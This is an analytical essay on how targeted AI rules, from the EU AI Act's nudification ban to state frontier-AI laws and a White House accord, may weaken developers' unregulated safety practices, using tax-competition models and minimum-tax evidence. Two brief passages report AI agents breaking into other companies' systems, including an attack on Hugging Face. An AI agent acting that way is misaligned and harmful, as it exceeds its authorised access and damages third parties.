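# How targeted AI regulation affects the safety practices it leaves unregulated

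## What targeted rules cover and what developers still decide

Governments mostly regulate artificial intelligence (AI) one practice at a time. One law bans a particular use, and another requires large developers to publish a safety plan. Companies still make many other decisions that affect safety, such as how long to test a model before release and what would make them stop training one. A targeted law can affect these decisions too, because a developer that has to spend more on one safeguard may spend less on another, or may find the other cheaper to keep. Economic theory gives reasons to expect that such laws weaken unregulated safeguards under some conditions, but direct evidence from AI is scarce, and the effect remains a hypothesis.

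Since 2 December 2026, for example, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that produce sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban covers "nudifier" apps built for this purpose and, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), any other system whose users could foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images because the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of such safeguards. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

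Suppose a developer's general model, sold in Europe, can write code and make pictures. Before the ban, the developer tested every new version for six weeks to see whether it could help with cyberattacks, and its own policy forbade release until an outside team had agreed. To comply with the ban, it builds an image filter. In the same month, it cuts the cyber testing to four weeks and drops the outside team. It still complies fully with the ban. Other articles of the AI Act require developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, but they don't specify how many weeks the testing must last.

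### The basic terms

A *safety term* is any condition a developer sets on how it builds, tests or releases its AI, or on how others may use it, in order to reduce harm. The image filter and the six weeks of testing are both safety terms. A *targeted rule* is a legal requirement or ban that covers only some AI practices or some actors. An *unregulated term* is a safety term that a particular targeted rule leaves the developer free to change, although another law may fix it.

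Nearly all AI legislation is targeted in this sense. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *Mapping AI Policy* that US state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. They sort AI laws by harm (such as deepfakes, biased decisions and security threats) and by actor, from chip manufacturers through model developers to end users. They advise lawmakers to identify the harm, and the actor best placed to prevent it, as precisely as possible. This is sensible advice for addressing a particular harm, but it also means that a well-drafted AI law will usually leave much else unregulated.

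The *spillover* of a rule is the change it causes in an unregulated term, compared with what would have happened without the rule. It can be negative or positive. To say whether a negative spillover matters, one has to set it against what the rule achieved. Write R for the harm that the regulated term prevents and U for the harm that the unregulated terms prevent, with the subscript 1 for the world with the rule and 0 for the world without it. Then

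spillover = U₁ − U₀

offset = (U₀ − U₁) / (R₁ − R₀)

The *offset* is the share of the gain on the regulated term that the developer's other changes cancel. Suppose the image filter prevents 10 units of harm and the shorter cyber testing adds 3 units. The offset is 30%, and the public is still 7 units better off. If the shorter testing adds 12 units instead, the offset is 120% and total safety is lower than it would have been without the rule, which is called a *backfire*.

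A rule with a negative spillover can still be worth having. Most rules would be well worth having with an offset of 30%, and even an offset of 90% leaves a small gain before compliance costs. To show that a rule made things worse, critics would have to show an offset above 100%, which is a much stronger claim than that developers cut back on some other safety practice.

The formulas add R and U as though the safeguards worked independently, but a shorter test may also miss faults in the image filter. They also need a common scale, and there is no agreed way to weigh intimate images that a filter blocks against cyberattacks that two more weeks of testing would have prevented. In practice, then, a researcher can often measure a spillover (in weeks, staff or published commitments) but cannot compute the offset.

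### What the main instruments fix

Five decisions recur in the last column of the table below: how long to test, what share of computing power ("compute") to give to safety research, under what conditions to pause, which customer uses to forbid, and how fast to develop the next model.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | What it fixes | What the developer still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, prohibited practices | In force; the bans on nudification and child abuse material apply since 2 December | A list of practices that nobody may sell or use in the EU | Testing time for other risks, safety compute, pause conditions, speed, and usage restrictions outside the banned practices |
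| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties apply since August 2025 | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data; for the most capable models also evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | Weeks of testing, safety compute, speed, most usage restrictions, and the point at which to pause, within the general duty to mitigate risk |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A public safety framework that the developer must follow, a report with each new model, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | What the framework promises on testing time and pausing; safety compute; speed; which uses to restrict, though it must publish general restrictions |
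| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | A framework and model reports as in California, incident reports within 72 hours, a disclosure statement to the state | Testing time, safety compute, pause conditions, usage restrictions and speed, on the same footing as in California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; audits start in 2028 | A framework, model reports and 72-hour incident reports, plus a yearly independent audit | The same five decisions; an auditor checks compliance with the framework requirements |
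| White House accord | Six companies signed on 29 September 2026; voluntary | Nothing in law; the companies promise internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | All five decisions, and also the choice of auditor and test method |

Some of the freedom in the European rows is temporary. According to Orrick, the duties for "high-risk" systems were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that entered into force in July, delayed them until December 2027 for one group of systems and August 2028 for another. None of the eight changes Orrick lists alters the content of the duties for general-purpose models. The meaning of the new ban is also not quite settled. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines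 until 8 January 2027.

The American state laws work differently from a ban. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires any company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations to write and publish a framework on catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, the use of outside assessors and the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The company must describe how it "approaches" each subject, but it decides how demanding that approach should be.

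If the imaginary developer's framework promises six weeks of cyber testing, the company has to test for six weeks as long as the promise stands. It may change the promise to four weeks if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. The six weeks are therefore an unregulated term in the sense defined above, because the developer can still lower them, though not in secret. The legislature knew it was leaving developers this discretion, and wrote in its findings that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

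New York's law follows the same plan. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and it counts a developer's failure to follow its own framework as a violation. The earlier version allowed $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules. The department may therefore set more of the terms later.

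*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois became the third state to adopt this template and the first to require audits. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the audit covers compliance with the act's framework requirements, and the auditor may see unredacted documents. That should make it harder for a developer to promise six weeks in its framework and deliver four, but it does much less about a framework that promises only four.

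Like a targeted rule, the White House accord covers some safety terms and leaves others to developers, but it is not itself a targeted rule because it has no legal force. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it; Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. President Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcement, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text names no common auditor or single testing method. The companies did agree to meet regularly to set standards, and the document acknowledges that its steps might one day become law.

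The accord sets no limit on speed, and this omission can matter a good deal in models of technological races. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Much safety practice still depends on developers' own decisions. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. They found that most risk management was still voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions were beginning to make some practices legal requirements. As of December 2026, California's is the only one of the three state laws in force.

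### Evasion, relocation and weakening that was coming anyway

*Evasion* happens on the term that the rule covers. An app maker evades the ban if it relabels a nudifier as a photo editor, with a filter that any user can switch off. The gain on the regulated term, R₁ − R₀, is then smaller than the lawmaker hoped, while the app maker's other terms may not have changed at all. The natural remedy is better enforcement, and the Commission seems to expect to need it. On the day the ban took effect, it asked Google, Apple and Meta about nudification apps on their services, according to The Brussels Times. Enforcing the ban can't prevent a spillover, because the developer who cuts cyber testing to four weeks has not broken it.

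In *relocation*, the regulated practice moves to another country. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil society groups, complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that companies can still export AI systems that the Act prohibits inside the EU. A firm that withdraws its nudifier from Europe and sells it elsewhere moves the harm to other people, which an export control might prevent. Again, the firm may not have changed its other safety practices. But relocation and changes to other safety practices can occur together, and a study that measured only a firm's practices in Europe could mistake one for the other.

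A spillover is harder to separate from *weakening that would have happened anyway*. The developer in the earlier example cut its testing from six weeks to four. If pressure from a rival's upcoming model would have reduced testing to five weeks without the ban, the ban's spillover is 4 − 5 = −1 week, half of the observed drop. If that pressure would instead have reduced testing to three weeks, and the ban kept it at four by making managers more careful, the spillover is +1 week, even though the observed drop is the same.

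Researchers cannot distinguish these cases by comparing what a company did before and after a rule, because the difference depends on what the figure would have been without the rule (five weeks or three). They can only estimate that figure, usually from companies the rule does not cover. SB 53's heavier duties start at $500 million in revenue, so a researcher might compare developers on either side of that line. If the smaller developers went from six weeks to five while the larger ones went from six to four over the same period, the estimated spillover is −1 week, assuming both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

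That assumption is doubtful for frontier AI. There are few large developers, and smaller ones compete with them, so a rule for large developers may also change how smaller ones behave. Companies can also adjust before a law takes effect, as they could in the three months after California's governor signed SB 53. Rules also tend to arrive when other things are changing. The White House accord followed a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into other companies' computer systems, and several developers were already calling for a slower pace. A company that changed its release conditions in October 2026 might have been reacting to the accord, the incidents or those calls.

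Dates can at least rule out some causes. Duball relays a *New York Times* report, based on company emails, that OpenAI executives pressed for faster model testing months before the company's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The September accord cannot have caused that pressure. The dates alone do not show whether an earlier law contributed to it, or to the changes several developers have made to their published policies since 2025.

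### Five ways a rule could move other terms

Five mechanisms could link a targeted rule to the terms it leaves free:

- When developers or countries compete for compute, talent or capital that can move, a rule that stops them competing on one safety term may push the competition onto the terms that remain open.
- A developer with a limited safety budget may take the staff and computing time for a required safeguard from safety work that no rule requires.
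- If a rule makes the company that deploys a model responsible for its safety, the company that built the model may do less, because someone further down the supply chain now deals with the risk.
- Where a rule fixes safeguards but not the pace of development, developers may use the added protection as a reason to move faster.
- If the law punishes a company for breaking its own published policy, its lawyers have a reason to keep the policy short and vague.

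Any of the five may produce no spillover, or a positive one. Safety terms may have no effect on compute or talent, and some engineers may prefer a careful employer. The abuse detection that a developer builds for the nudification ban may also catch fraud. A deployer that carries the legal risk can demand more testing from its supplier before signing a contract. A safeguard that takes weeks to build may delay a release. A developer that faces a fine for breaking a promise could write a weaker promise next year, but it could also keep the six weeks of testing it would otherwise have cut.

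## How competition for mobile resources can shift safety terms

Economists have studied this kind of competition mainly through taxes. A town that raises its tax on business property collects more money for its schools, but some businesses may build their next factory in another town. If every town worries about this, they may all tax and spend less than their residents would like. AI developers may face a similar problem if investors and engineers can leave companies with strict safety terms. This theory was developed for governments, so its results apply to AI only to the extent that developers resemble towns.

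### The tax-competition model

The standard model dates from 1986. Zodrow and Mieszkowski (1986), in *Pigou, Tiebout, Property Taxation, and the Underprovision of Local Public Goods*, divide a country into many identical jurisdictions, which one can picture as towns. Each town has the same amount of land. The country also has a fixed stock of capital (buildings, machines and so on), which can move freely and therefore earns the same return after tax, r, in every town. Residents stay where they are, and they own equal shares of their town's land and of the country's capital. Each government tries to make its residents as well off as it can, and pays for public services P with two taxes:

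P = TK + H

Here T is the tax on each unit of capital, K is the amount of capital in the town, and H is a head tax, which residents owe regardless of what they do.

Firms in a town keep adding capital until the last unit produces just enough to cover r + T. If the town raises T, some capital no longer earns its cost there and leaves, and the town's land then yields less income. Write e for the percentage of its capital that a town expects to lose when it raises T by 1%. The government stops raising T when

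value to residents of one more dollar of services = 1 / (1 − e) dollars

If e is 0.2, the government stops adding services when residents would value another dollar of them at $1.25. Residents would pay for more, but the government doesn't supply more because it fears losing capital.

In equilibrium no capital leaves, because the towns are identical and all choose the same tax. If they all raised T by one dollar together, r would fall by one dollar, capital would stay where it was, and capital owners would bear the whole tax. Every town would be better off, but each takes r and the other towns' taxes as given, so none raises its tax alone. This is a *race to the bottom* in the strict sense, in which competitors each hold down a standard to attract or keep something mobile, until all are below the level they would jointly choose.

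If a town could set the head tax H freely, it would pay for everything that way, leave capital untaxed and provide the right amount of services. The race occurs only because the law limits H and forces towns to tax capital, which can leave. Zodrow and Mieszkowski show that a lower limit on H always means fewer services for residents. Their result for services to firms is weaker. Towns that rely on the capital tax alone still provide too little, but when towns use both taxes, a lower H could in theory lead to more spending, because better services can make capital less likely to leave.

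In *A theory of interregional tax competition*, Wilson (1986) studied the same problem with a general-equilibrium model, in which all prices adjust to one another. He defined tax competition exactly and showed that it can exist but does not have to, so the theory's founders did not treat the race as inevitable.

### From towns to developers

In the AI version, developers replace towns, and their safety terms replace the tax because strict terms can make it slower or more expensive to use resources at a company. The mobile resources are compute, talent and capital. An investor in a hurry might prefer a developer that tests its models for four weeks to one that tests for six. A researcher might leave a laboratory where every large experiment needs approval, and a cloud company might rent its chips to whichever developer will use them soonest. If developers fear such losses, each may choose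 weaker terms than they would if they all decided together. This behavior by investors, researchers and cloud companies is an assumption of the model, and whether it happens in practice is an empirical question.

A law that raised every safety term at every developer would correspond to all the towns raising T together. On the model's assumptions, this would make the developers themselves better off, since none would lose resources to a rival. A targeted rule sets a *floor*, or legal minimum, for only one safety term and leaves the others free. Tax economists call the equivalent arrangement *partial coordination*, in which an agreement or law fixes one instrument of competition and the competitors can still change the rest.

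### What partial coordination achieves

Fuest and Huber (1999), in *Can Tax Coordination Work?*, examined proposals for minimum taxes in the European Union and concluded that national governments have an incentive to neutralise a common minimum rate by changing taxes that the agreement doesn't cover. Wehke, in *Tax Competition and Partial Coordination*, describes how this happens in their model. Each government has four instruments: a corporate tax, a tax on interest income, a value-added tax, and depreciation allowances, which let companies deduct the declining value of their equipment. A government that has to raise its corporate tax can grant larger deductions, so that investment costs a company the same as before. The minimum rate then has no effect on welfare.

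This result depends on the assumption that governments can always undo the change completely. Wehke contrasts it with the economist Brian Copeland's 1990 model of trade negotiations. In that model, two governments jointly lower one trade barrier, and each then sets a second barrier as it likes. The negotiations still raise welfare as long as the second barrier is not a perfect substitute for the first.

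Wehke's own model falls between these extremes. Many small, identical countries tax mobile capital and immobile workers to pay for a public good. They agree to raise the capital tax together, but each can then change its wage tax. The joint increase moves no capital, but each unit of capital now brings in more revenue, so a government would lose more if capital left. A wage tax reduces employment and makes capital less productive in that country, so each government expects a high wage tax to drive capital away and cuts its own. Because they all do the same, none gains any capital, and the cuts cancel part of the benefit of the agreement.

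Wage tax cuts don't normally cancel the whole gain, because wage taxes also affect how much people work. A government that cut its wage tax far enough to restore the old competition for capital would also disturb its labour market. Under assumptions about labour supply that Wehke considers plausible, the remaining gain is never negative, and it falls to zero only in the limiting case where firms must use capital and labour in fixed proportions.

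The outcome is worse if the countries agree on the wage tax but leave each free to set its own capital tax. When they all change the capital tax together, neither capital nor employment moves, so nothing stops them from cutting it. If workers' responsiveness to wages (the elasticity of labour supply) is constant, these cuts cancel the whole gain from the agreement. If it varies with the wage, the agreement can do some good or some harm.

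The size of the offset depends on what else a developer would lose by weakening the unregulated term. The developer that shortened its cyber testing after building an image filter also increased its risk of a damaging incident. If its managers care about that risk for its own sake, they have a reason to stop well short of a full offset.

*Tax evasion, fiscal competition and economic integration* (Cremer and Gahvari, 2000) adds enforcement to the problem. In its model, governments choose both a tax rate and how often to audit taxpayers, and competition makes both too low. Setting a common tax rate alone still leaves too few audits. When the countries differ, a common rate can make both countries worse off and may lead to evasion in one where taxpayers were honest. The AI equivalent would be a law that fixes the number of weeks of testing but not how many testers work on it or how hard they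 try to break the model. The company would then test for the required number of weeks but do less testing in that time, which is closer to evasion than to a spillover onto another risk.

Partial coordination can also backfire without any evasion. In Marchand, Pestieau and Sato (2002), in *Can Partial Fiscal Coordination Be Welfare Worsening?*, capital and workers can both move between small, identical countries, and governments use taxes only to redistribute income from capital owners to poorer workers. Competition drives every tax to zero. The governments would jointly like to tax capital and subsidise wages, but they can agree only on a minimum capital tax. Each country now earns revenue from the capital it hosts, so it wants to attract more. How it does so depends on the technology:

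change in the labour tax per unit of capital tax = F_KL / F_KK

F_KK is the effect of more capital on capital's own productivity, and is negative. F_KL is the effect of more workers on capital's productivity. If extra workers make capital less productive, F_KL is also negative, and each country taxes workers to try to attract capital. Because every country does the same, none succeeds, and the workers the minimum tax was supposed to help end up poorer. If extra workers make capital more productive, each country subsidises wages instead, and the minimum tax does good. Wehke objects that Marchand and his co-authors' assumption that redistribution raises welfare is rather ad hoc, but whether countries respond by taxing or subsidising wages doesn't depend on it. The same minimum can weaken or strengthen the policy left unregulated, depending on how the two affect the resource that everyone is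 competing for.

### A worked example with two safety terms

The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Two identical developers, i and j, each choose a regulated term a (say, the strength of an image filter) and an unregulated term b (the thoroughness of cyber testing). Both terms use the same units of strictness. T now stands for their total, a + b, and k stands for the resources a developer attracts. Each developer starts at a = 4 and b = 6. A law then raises a to 7 for both.

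A developer's best choice is the level of strictness at which a small increase would bring equal gains and losses. To find it, economists set the derivative of the developer's payoff to zero, which they call the first-order condition.

*Full offset.* Suppose resources respond only to the difference between the two developers, and a developer's payoff is its total strictness multiplied by its resources:

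kᵢ = 50 − 5(Tᵢ − Tⱼ), payoff = Tᵢkᵢ

The first-order condition is 50 − 5(Tᵢ − Tⱼ) − 5Tᵢ = 0. Identical developers choose the same total, so the middle term is zero and T = 10. The condition depends on a only through T, so a law that raises a to 7 leaves T at 10, and b falls to 3. If both developers had kept b at 6, each would still have had 50 units of resources. But at T = 13, a small increase in strictness adds 50 per unit to a developer's payoff and subtracts 65, so each has a reason to cut b whether or not its rival does.

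*No spillover.* Keep the same formula for resources, but let the developer value each safeguard for its own sake:

payoff = 20 ln a + 30 ln b + k

Because of the natural logarithm, ln, each further unit of a safeguard is worth less than the previous one. The conditions are 20/a = 5 and 30/b = 5, so a = 4 and b = 6. After the law, only the condition for b still applies. It doesn't contain a, so b stays at 6 and total strictness rises to 13.

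*Partial offset.* Finally, suppose resources can either move to the rival or leave the industry, as when investors put their money into medicine or housing.

kᵢ = K − 5(Tᵢ − Tⱼ) − 0.25Tᵢ², payoff = 40 ln a + 60 ln b + k

K is a constant. The conditions are 40/a = 5 + 0.5T and 60/b = 5 + 0.5T. At T = 10 the right-hand side is 10, which again gives a = 4 and b = 6. After the law, T equals 7 + b, so

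60/b = 8.5 + 0.5b

b² + 17b − 120 = 0

b = (−17 + √769) / 2 ≈ 5.37

Each extra unit of strictness now drives away more resources than the one before. The law has made both developers stricter, so the last bit of cyber testing drives away more resources than it used to, and they cut cyber testing by about 0.63 units.

To judge the law, we also need to know how much harm each term prevents. Suppose a unit of b prevents twice as much harm as a unit of a, so protection equals a + 2b. Before the law, protection was 16.

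| | Full offset | No spillover | Partial offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| b after the law | 3 | 6 | 5.37 |
| Total strictness T | 10 | 13 | 12.37 |
| Protection, a + 2b | 13 | 19 | 17.7 |
| Offset if both terms prevent equal harm per unit | 100% | 0% | 21% |
| Offset if b prevents twice as much | 200% | 0% | 42% |

When total strictness stays at 10, the law increases harm because developers replace a more useful safeguard with a less useful one. Under the partial offset, the law still reduces harm, and would increase it only if a unit of b prevented more than 4.7 times as much harm as a unit of a.

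The formulas for the partial offset also show the race to the bottom. If the two developers could agree on both terms, neither would worry about losing resources to the other, and the conditions would become 40/a = 0.5T and 60/b = 0.5T. They would choose a ≈ 5.7 and b ≈ 8.5. The law moves a past its agreed level and b further away from its own.

Even a full offset has a limit, because b cannot fall below zero. With the payoff Tᵢkᵢ, a floor of 10 on a reduces b to zero, and any higher floor must raise total strictness. With a floor of 12, for example, the developers drop cyber testing and T rises to 12. But if cyber testing was worth twice as much, protection is then only 12, and the floor would have to exceed 16 before the public was better off than with no law.

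One formula covers all these results. For a small increase in a that binds both developers,

change in b per unit of a = (s − c) / (c + d)

Here s is how much each unit of a adds to the benefit of the next unit of b, c is how much each unit of strictness adds to the resources lost from the next unit, and d is how quickly the benefit of further b declines as b grows. When the spillover is zero, s and c are zero. In the partial case, s is 0, c is 0.5 and d starts at about 1.67, so b initially falls by 0.23 for each unit of a. With the payoff Tᵢkᵢ, s and d are zero and c is 5, so b falls by 1 for each unit of a, a full offset.

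The spillover is positive when s is larger than c. A developer may test more if the team that builds the image filter also creates tools that make cyber testing more informative. It may also test more if the investors who most dislike safety rules leave early, because c is then negative and further strictness drives away fewer of the remaining investors.

### Rules against special treatment

Some targeted rules forbid competitors from treating their most mobile customers better than the rest. Tax economists have debated a similar policy for decades: a ban on tax breaks for businesses that could easily move abroad. Janeba and Smart (2001), in *Is Targeted Tax Competition Less Harmful Than Its Remedies?*, give the example of Ireland, which taxed manufacturing and financial services at 10% and other sectors at 24%. Under pressure from the European Union, Ireland replaced both rates with a single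 rate of 12.5% on most corporate income. This raised the tax on the more mobile businesses but cut the tax on the others by almost half.

Keen (2001), in *Preferential Regimes Can Make Tax Competition Less Harmful*, argued that it is a mistake to ban special tax breaks for mobile businesses. These tax breaks confine governments' fiercest competition to one part of the tax system. If a government must charge every business the same rate, it competes by lowering that rate, even for businesses that would never have left. In Keen's model, a ban always makes tax competition worse.

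Keen's conclusion depends on his assumptions about the tax base, meaning the income or property that a government can tax. Wilson's *Tax Competition with and without Preferential Treatment of A Highly-Mobile Tax Base* describes Keen's model as having two identical countries that try to maximise revenue from two tax bases. One base is more mobile than the other, but the total size of each is fixed. A 1999 model by Janeba and Peters gave the opposite result. In their model, one base moves at the slightest difference in tax and the other cannot move at all. The bases also shrink when taxes rise, and the countries differ, so one of them may stop competing for the mobile base.

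Janeba and Smart built a more general model that allows for both possibilities. Invented numbers can illustrate its linear version. Each of two countries has two tax bases, each of size 1 when untaxed. If one country alone raises its rate on the mobile base by 0.1, it loses 0.2 of that base. The same increase on the other base loses it 0.1. Suppose first that, as in Keen's model, nothing is lost when both countries raise their rates together. With separate rates, each country charges 0.5 on the mobile base and 1 on the other, and collects 1.5. With a single rate for both bases, competition leads each country to charge 0.67 and collect only 1.33.

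Now suppose investors can also leave both countries, so that a joint increase of 0.1 shrinks each base by 0.08. Separate rates settle at 0.36 and 0.56, and each country collects 0.564. A ban on special treatment brings both rates to 0.43 and raises each country's revenue slightly, to 0.567. The countries lose little by lowering the higher rate because it was already close to the point where raising it further would bring in no more revenue. Allowing a small difference between the rates would raise even more revenue than a complete ban, as Janeba and Smart show for cases where the two bases respond alike, and roughly linearly, to joint increases.

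Later results are mixed. Wilson found that if one base is perfectly mobile and the other cannot move, identical countries collect the same average revenue with or without a ban. If the second base can move a little, he agrees with Keen. *Preferential Tax Regimes with Asymmetric Countries* (2006) extends Keen's result to countries of different sizes. However, *The Gains from Preferential Tax Regimes Reconsidered* cites a 2005 model by Haupt and Peters in which tax breaks can do more harm than a ban, even though the total bases are fixed, because investors prefer to stay at home.

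An AI developer might similarly offer looser usage restrictions to a few large customers who could easily switch to a rival, and stricter ones to everyone else. A law requiring the same restrictions for all customers would probably tighten them for the large customers, but it could also loosen them for everyone else. Average strictness would fall under Keen's assumptions, but it might rise if many customers would rather give up AI than accept strict terms from any developer. Janeba and Smart also assume that a tax on one base has no effect on the other base, which is hard to believe of safety terms that apply to the same underlying model.

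### Where developers differ from governments

The most obvious difference is that developers don't collect taxes. A tax transfers money from capital owners to the government, so when every country raises it together, the public gains what the owners lose. Six weeks of testing uses up time and compute and brings in no money, so developers might not want a joint increase in safety terms even if they didn't fear losing resources to each other.

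The countries in Wehke's model cut their wage taxes because each unit of capital paid more tax after the agreement. An image filter doesn't normally make a company's computers more valuable to it in this way. Under the payoff Tᵢkᵢ, a stricter developer does get more from each unit of resources, but that is built into the formula. A full offset might therefore seem impossible for a company that collects no tax.

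It is still possible if the payoff is instead 50 ln T + k, in which a developer gains nothing extra from its resources by being strict. The condition becomes 50/T = 5, so T is again 10 and b again falls to 3. This only requires the developer to treat the two terms as interchangeable. A company that wants to look about as careful as its rivals, and doesn't mind which safeguards achieve this, might come close to doing so. But a company that keeps its cyber tests because it fears a cyberattack would not accept a better image filter in their place, since the filter does nothing to prevent an attack.

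Resource owners may also prefer strict terms. The minus sign before 5(Tᵢ − Tⱼ) reflects an assumption that they prefer looser ones. If some investors fear lawsuits and some engineers want to work for a careful company, the sign could be positive, and developers would compete by becoming stricter until further safeguards became too expensive. Preferences may also differ by safeguard. A customer may welcome strong security for its own data but resent a long wait for the next model. Developers competing for that customer would have reason to cut testing time but not security, whichever of the two the law had fixed.

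The towns in Zodrow and Mieszkowski's model raced to the bottom because they couldn't raise enough money from a tax that didn't drive capital away. A developer with large profits from existing products may be able to pay for safety work without asking its investors or engineers to give anything up. It then has less reason to cut safety work to attract them, though this doesn't protect safeguards that delay a release.

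Towns in the model are also too small to affect the return on capital, but there are only a few frontier developers. In the model by Marchand and his co-authors, when one of J identical countries raises its capital tax by a dollar, the return on capital everywhere falls by 1/J dollars. Using capital in that country then costs 99 cents more if there are a hundred countries, but only 50 cents more if there are two. If resources move between developers in the same way, a developer would drive away fewer resources by becoming stricter if it had one competitor than if it had 99.

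Finally, a rule that binds every rival doesn't change their relative position. Developers who all have to build the same filter lose nothing to one another, which is a serious objection to the idea that competition for resources causes negative spillovers. In the examples above, a common rule weakened b only where strictness in a reduced the benefit of b or raised the cost of keeping it. A rule that covers only some developers can weaken b without either condition.

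Suppose that a developer short of compute and staff values an extra unit more than one with plenty, so that the payoff is 20 ln a + 30 ln b + 50 ln k. Resources again respond only to the difference in strictness, and both developers still start at a = 4 and b = 6. If the law raises a to 7 for both, b stays at 6. If it binds only developer i, then i loses resources to j, values each remaining unit more, and cuts b to about 5.3. Developer j now has more resources and values an extra unit less, so it raises its own b to about 6.7.

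A researcher who used the uncovered company as a comparison would overestimate the spillover from a one-sided rule like this. The real spillover on developer i is about −0.7, but the gap between the two developers, which were equal before the law, is about −1.4, twice as large. Comparing developers above and below the revenue threshold in California's SB 53 could produce the same error if investment or staff move from larger developers to smaller ones.

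## What followed when governments limited one form of competition

The theory can be checked against what governments did after agreeing to restrict one way of competing for mobile business while leaving others open. The largest case is the global minimum tax on multinational companies. After governments agreed on it, corporate tax rates stopped falling, and several countries redesigned their tax incentives so that companies would keep the benefit. It is still unknown how much of the gain from the tax those incentives cancelled. Older studies show that governments react to their rivals' taxes, enforcement and labour standards, though not always by weakening their own.

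### How the minimum tax left subsidies open

In October 2021, more than 135 countries and territories agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15% tax on their profits wherever they operate. *Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Domestic Tax Legislation* (Koch, Ostermann and Spengel, 2026) describes how the minimum is applied. A company's effective tax rate in a country is the tax it pays there divided by the profit it makes there. If that rate is below 15%, a government can collect the difference as a top-up tax. The low-tax country can collect it first. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country can, and after that other countries where the company has subsidiaries. A country that undercuts 15% may therefore be giving revenue to another government.

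The global minimum tax agreement applies only to companies with more than €750 million in annual revenue, and it exempts some profit linked to payroll and physical assets. Vella (2025), in *The Global Minimum Tax and The Future of International Taxation*, describes this exemption as a compromise between governments that wanted only to stop companies from moving profits on paper and governments that also wanted to limit competition for factories and staff.

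Governments can also still give companies money. If a company owes too little tax to use all of a refundable tax credit, the government pays it the rest in cash. Under the 2021 rules, a refundable credit payable within four years counts as extra income for the company, whereas an ordinary credit counts as a reduction in its tax. This difference largely determines whether a company keeps the benefit of a subsidy under the minimum tax.

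Suppose a company makes a profit of 100 in a country with a 15% tax rate, and the government wants to give it 10 in support. For simplicity, this example leaves out the exemption for payroll and assets. The last column shows a treatment that negotiators added in January 2026.

| | Ordinary credit | Refundable credit | Ordinary credit under the 2026 exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax that counts | 5 | 15 | 15 |
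| Income that counts | 100 | 110 | 100 |
| Effective rate | 5% | 13.6% | 15% |
| Top-up tax | 10 | 1.5 | 0 |
| What the company pays after support | 15 | 6.5 | 5 |

The top-up tax takes back all of an ordinary credit of 10, but the company keeps 8.5 if the credit is refundable. A refundable credit of about 17.6 would reduce its net payment to zero. Vella points out that cash grants work the same way, so a country that is able and willing to pay can compete below the 15% floor. A country that replaces an ordinary credit with a refundable one of the same size gives up 8.5 of the 10 that the minimum tax would otherwise have raised, an offset of 85%.

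A country's own top-up tax loses its official recognition if the country hands the money back through related benefits, though it isn't yet clear which support is acceptable. Refundable credits also cost a government cash, while a tax holiday only reduces what it collects. Koch and colleagues expect this to hurt developing countries, many of which relied on tax holidays and can't afford to replace them.

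### What countries did between 2021 and 2026

Koch and colleagues tracked corporate tax rates in 223 tax systems. The average rate among members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell from 24.7% in 2015 to 23.3% in 2021, then rose to 24.2% by 2025. In the 33 places with rates below 15% in 2021, the average rose from 5.9% to 7.5%. Most of the increase came from small economies such as Bermuda and the Maldives, which both raised their rates from 0% to 15%. Ireland kept its rate of 12.5% and Hungary its 9%, but both introduced a domestic top-up tax for large multinationals.

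The timing fits the agreement, and Bermuda, Gibraltar and the United Arab Emirates explicitly linked their increases to it. But the pandemic had also strained public finances, which could have stopped the fall in rates elsewhere even without the agreement.

Several governments did turn to the form of competition that the agreement still allowed. Koch and colleagues name Barbados, Belgium, Brazil, Hungary, Ireland, Israel, the Netherlands and Singapore as countries that introduced or redesigned tax credits to get the favourable treatment. Bermuda is the clearest case. Its government announced new credits alongside the 15% tax to keep the territory attractive to investors, and one of these credits rewards insurers for employing people and spending money there. Other governments have looked beyond corporate taxes, for instance at income tax relief for highly qualified employees.

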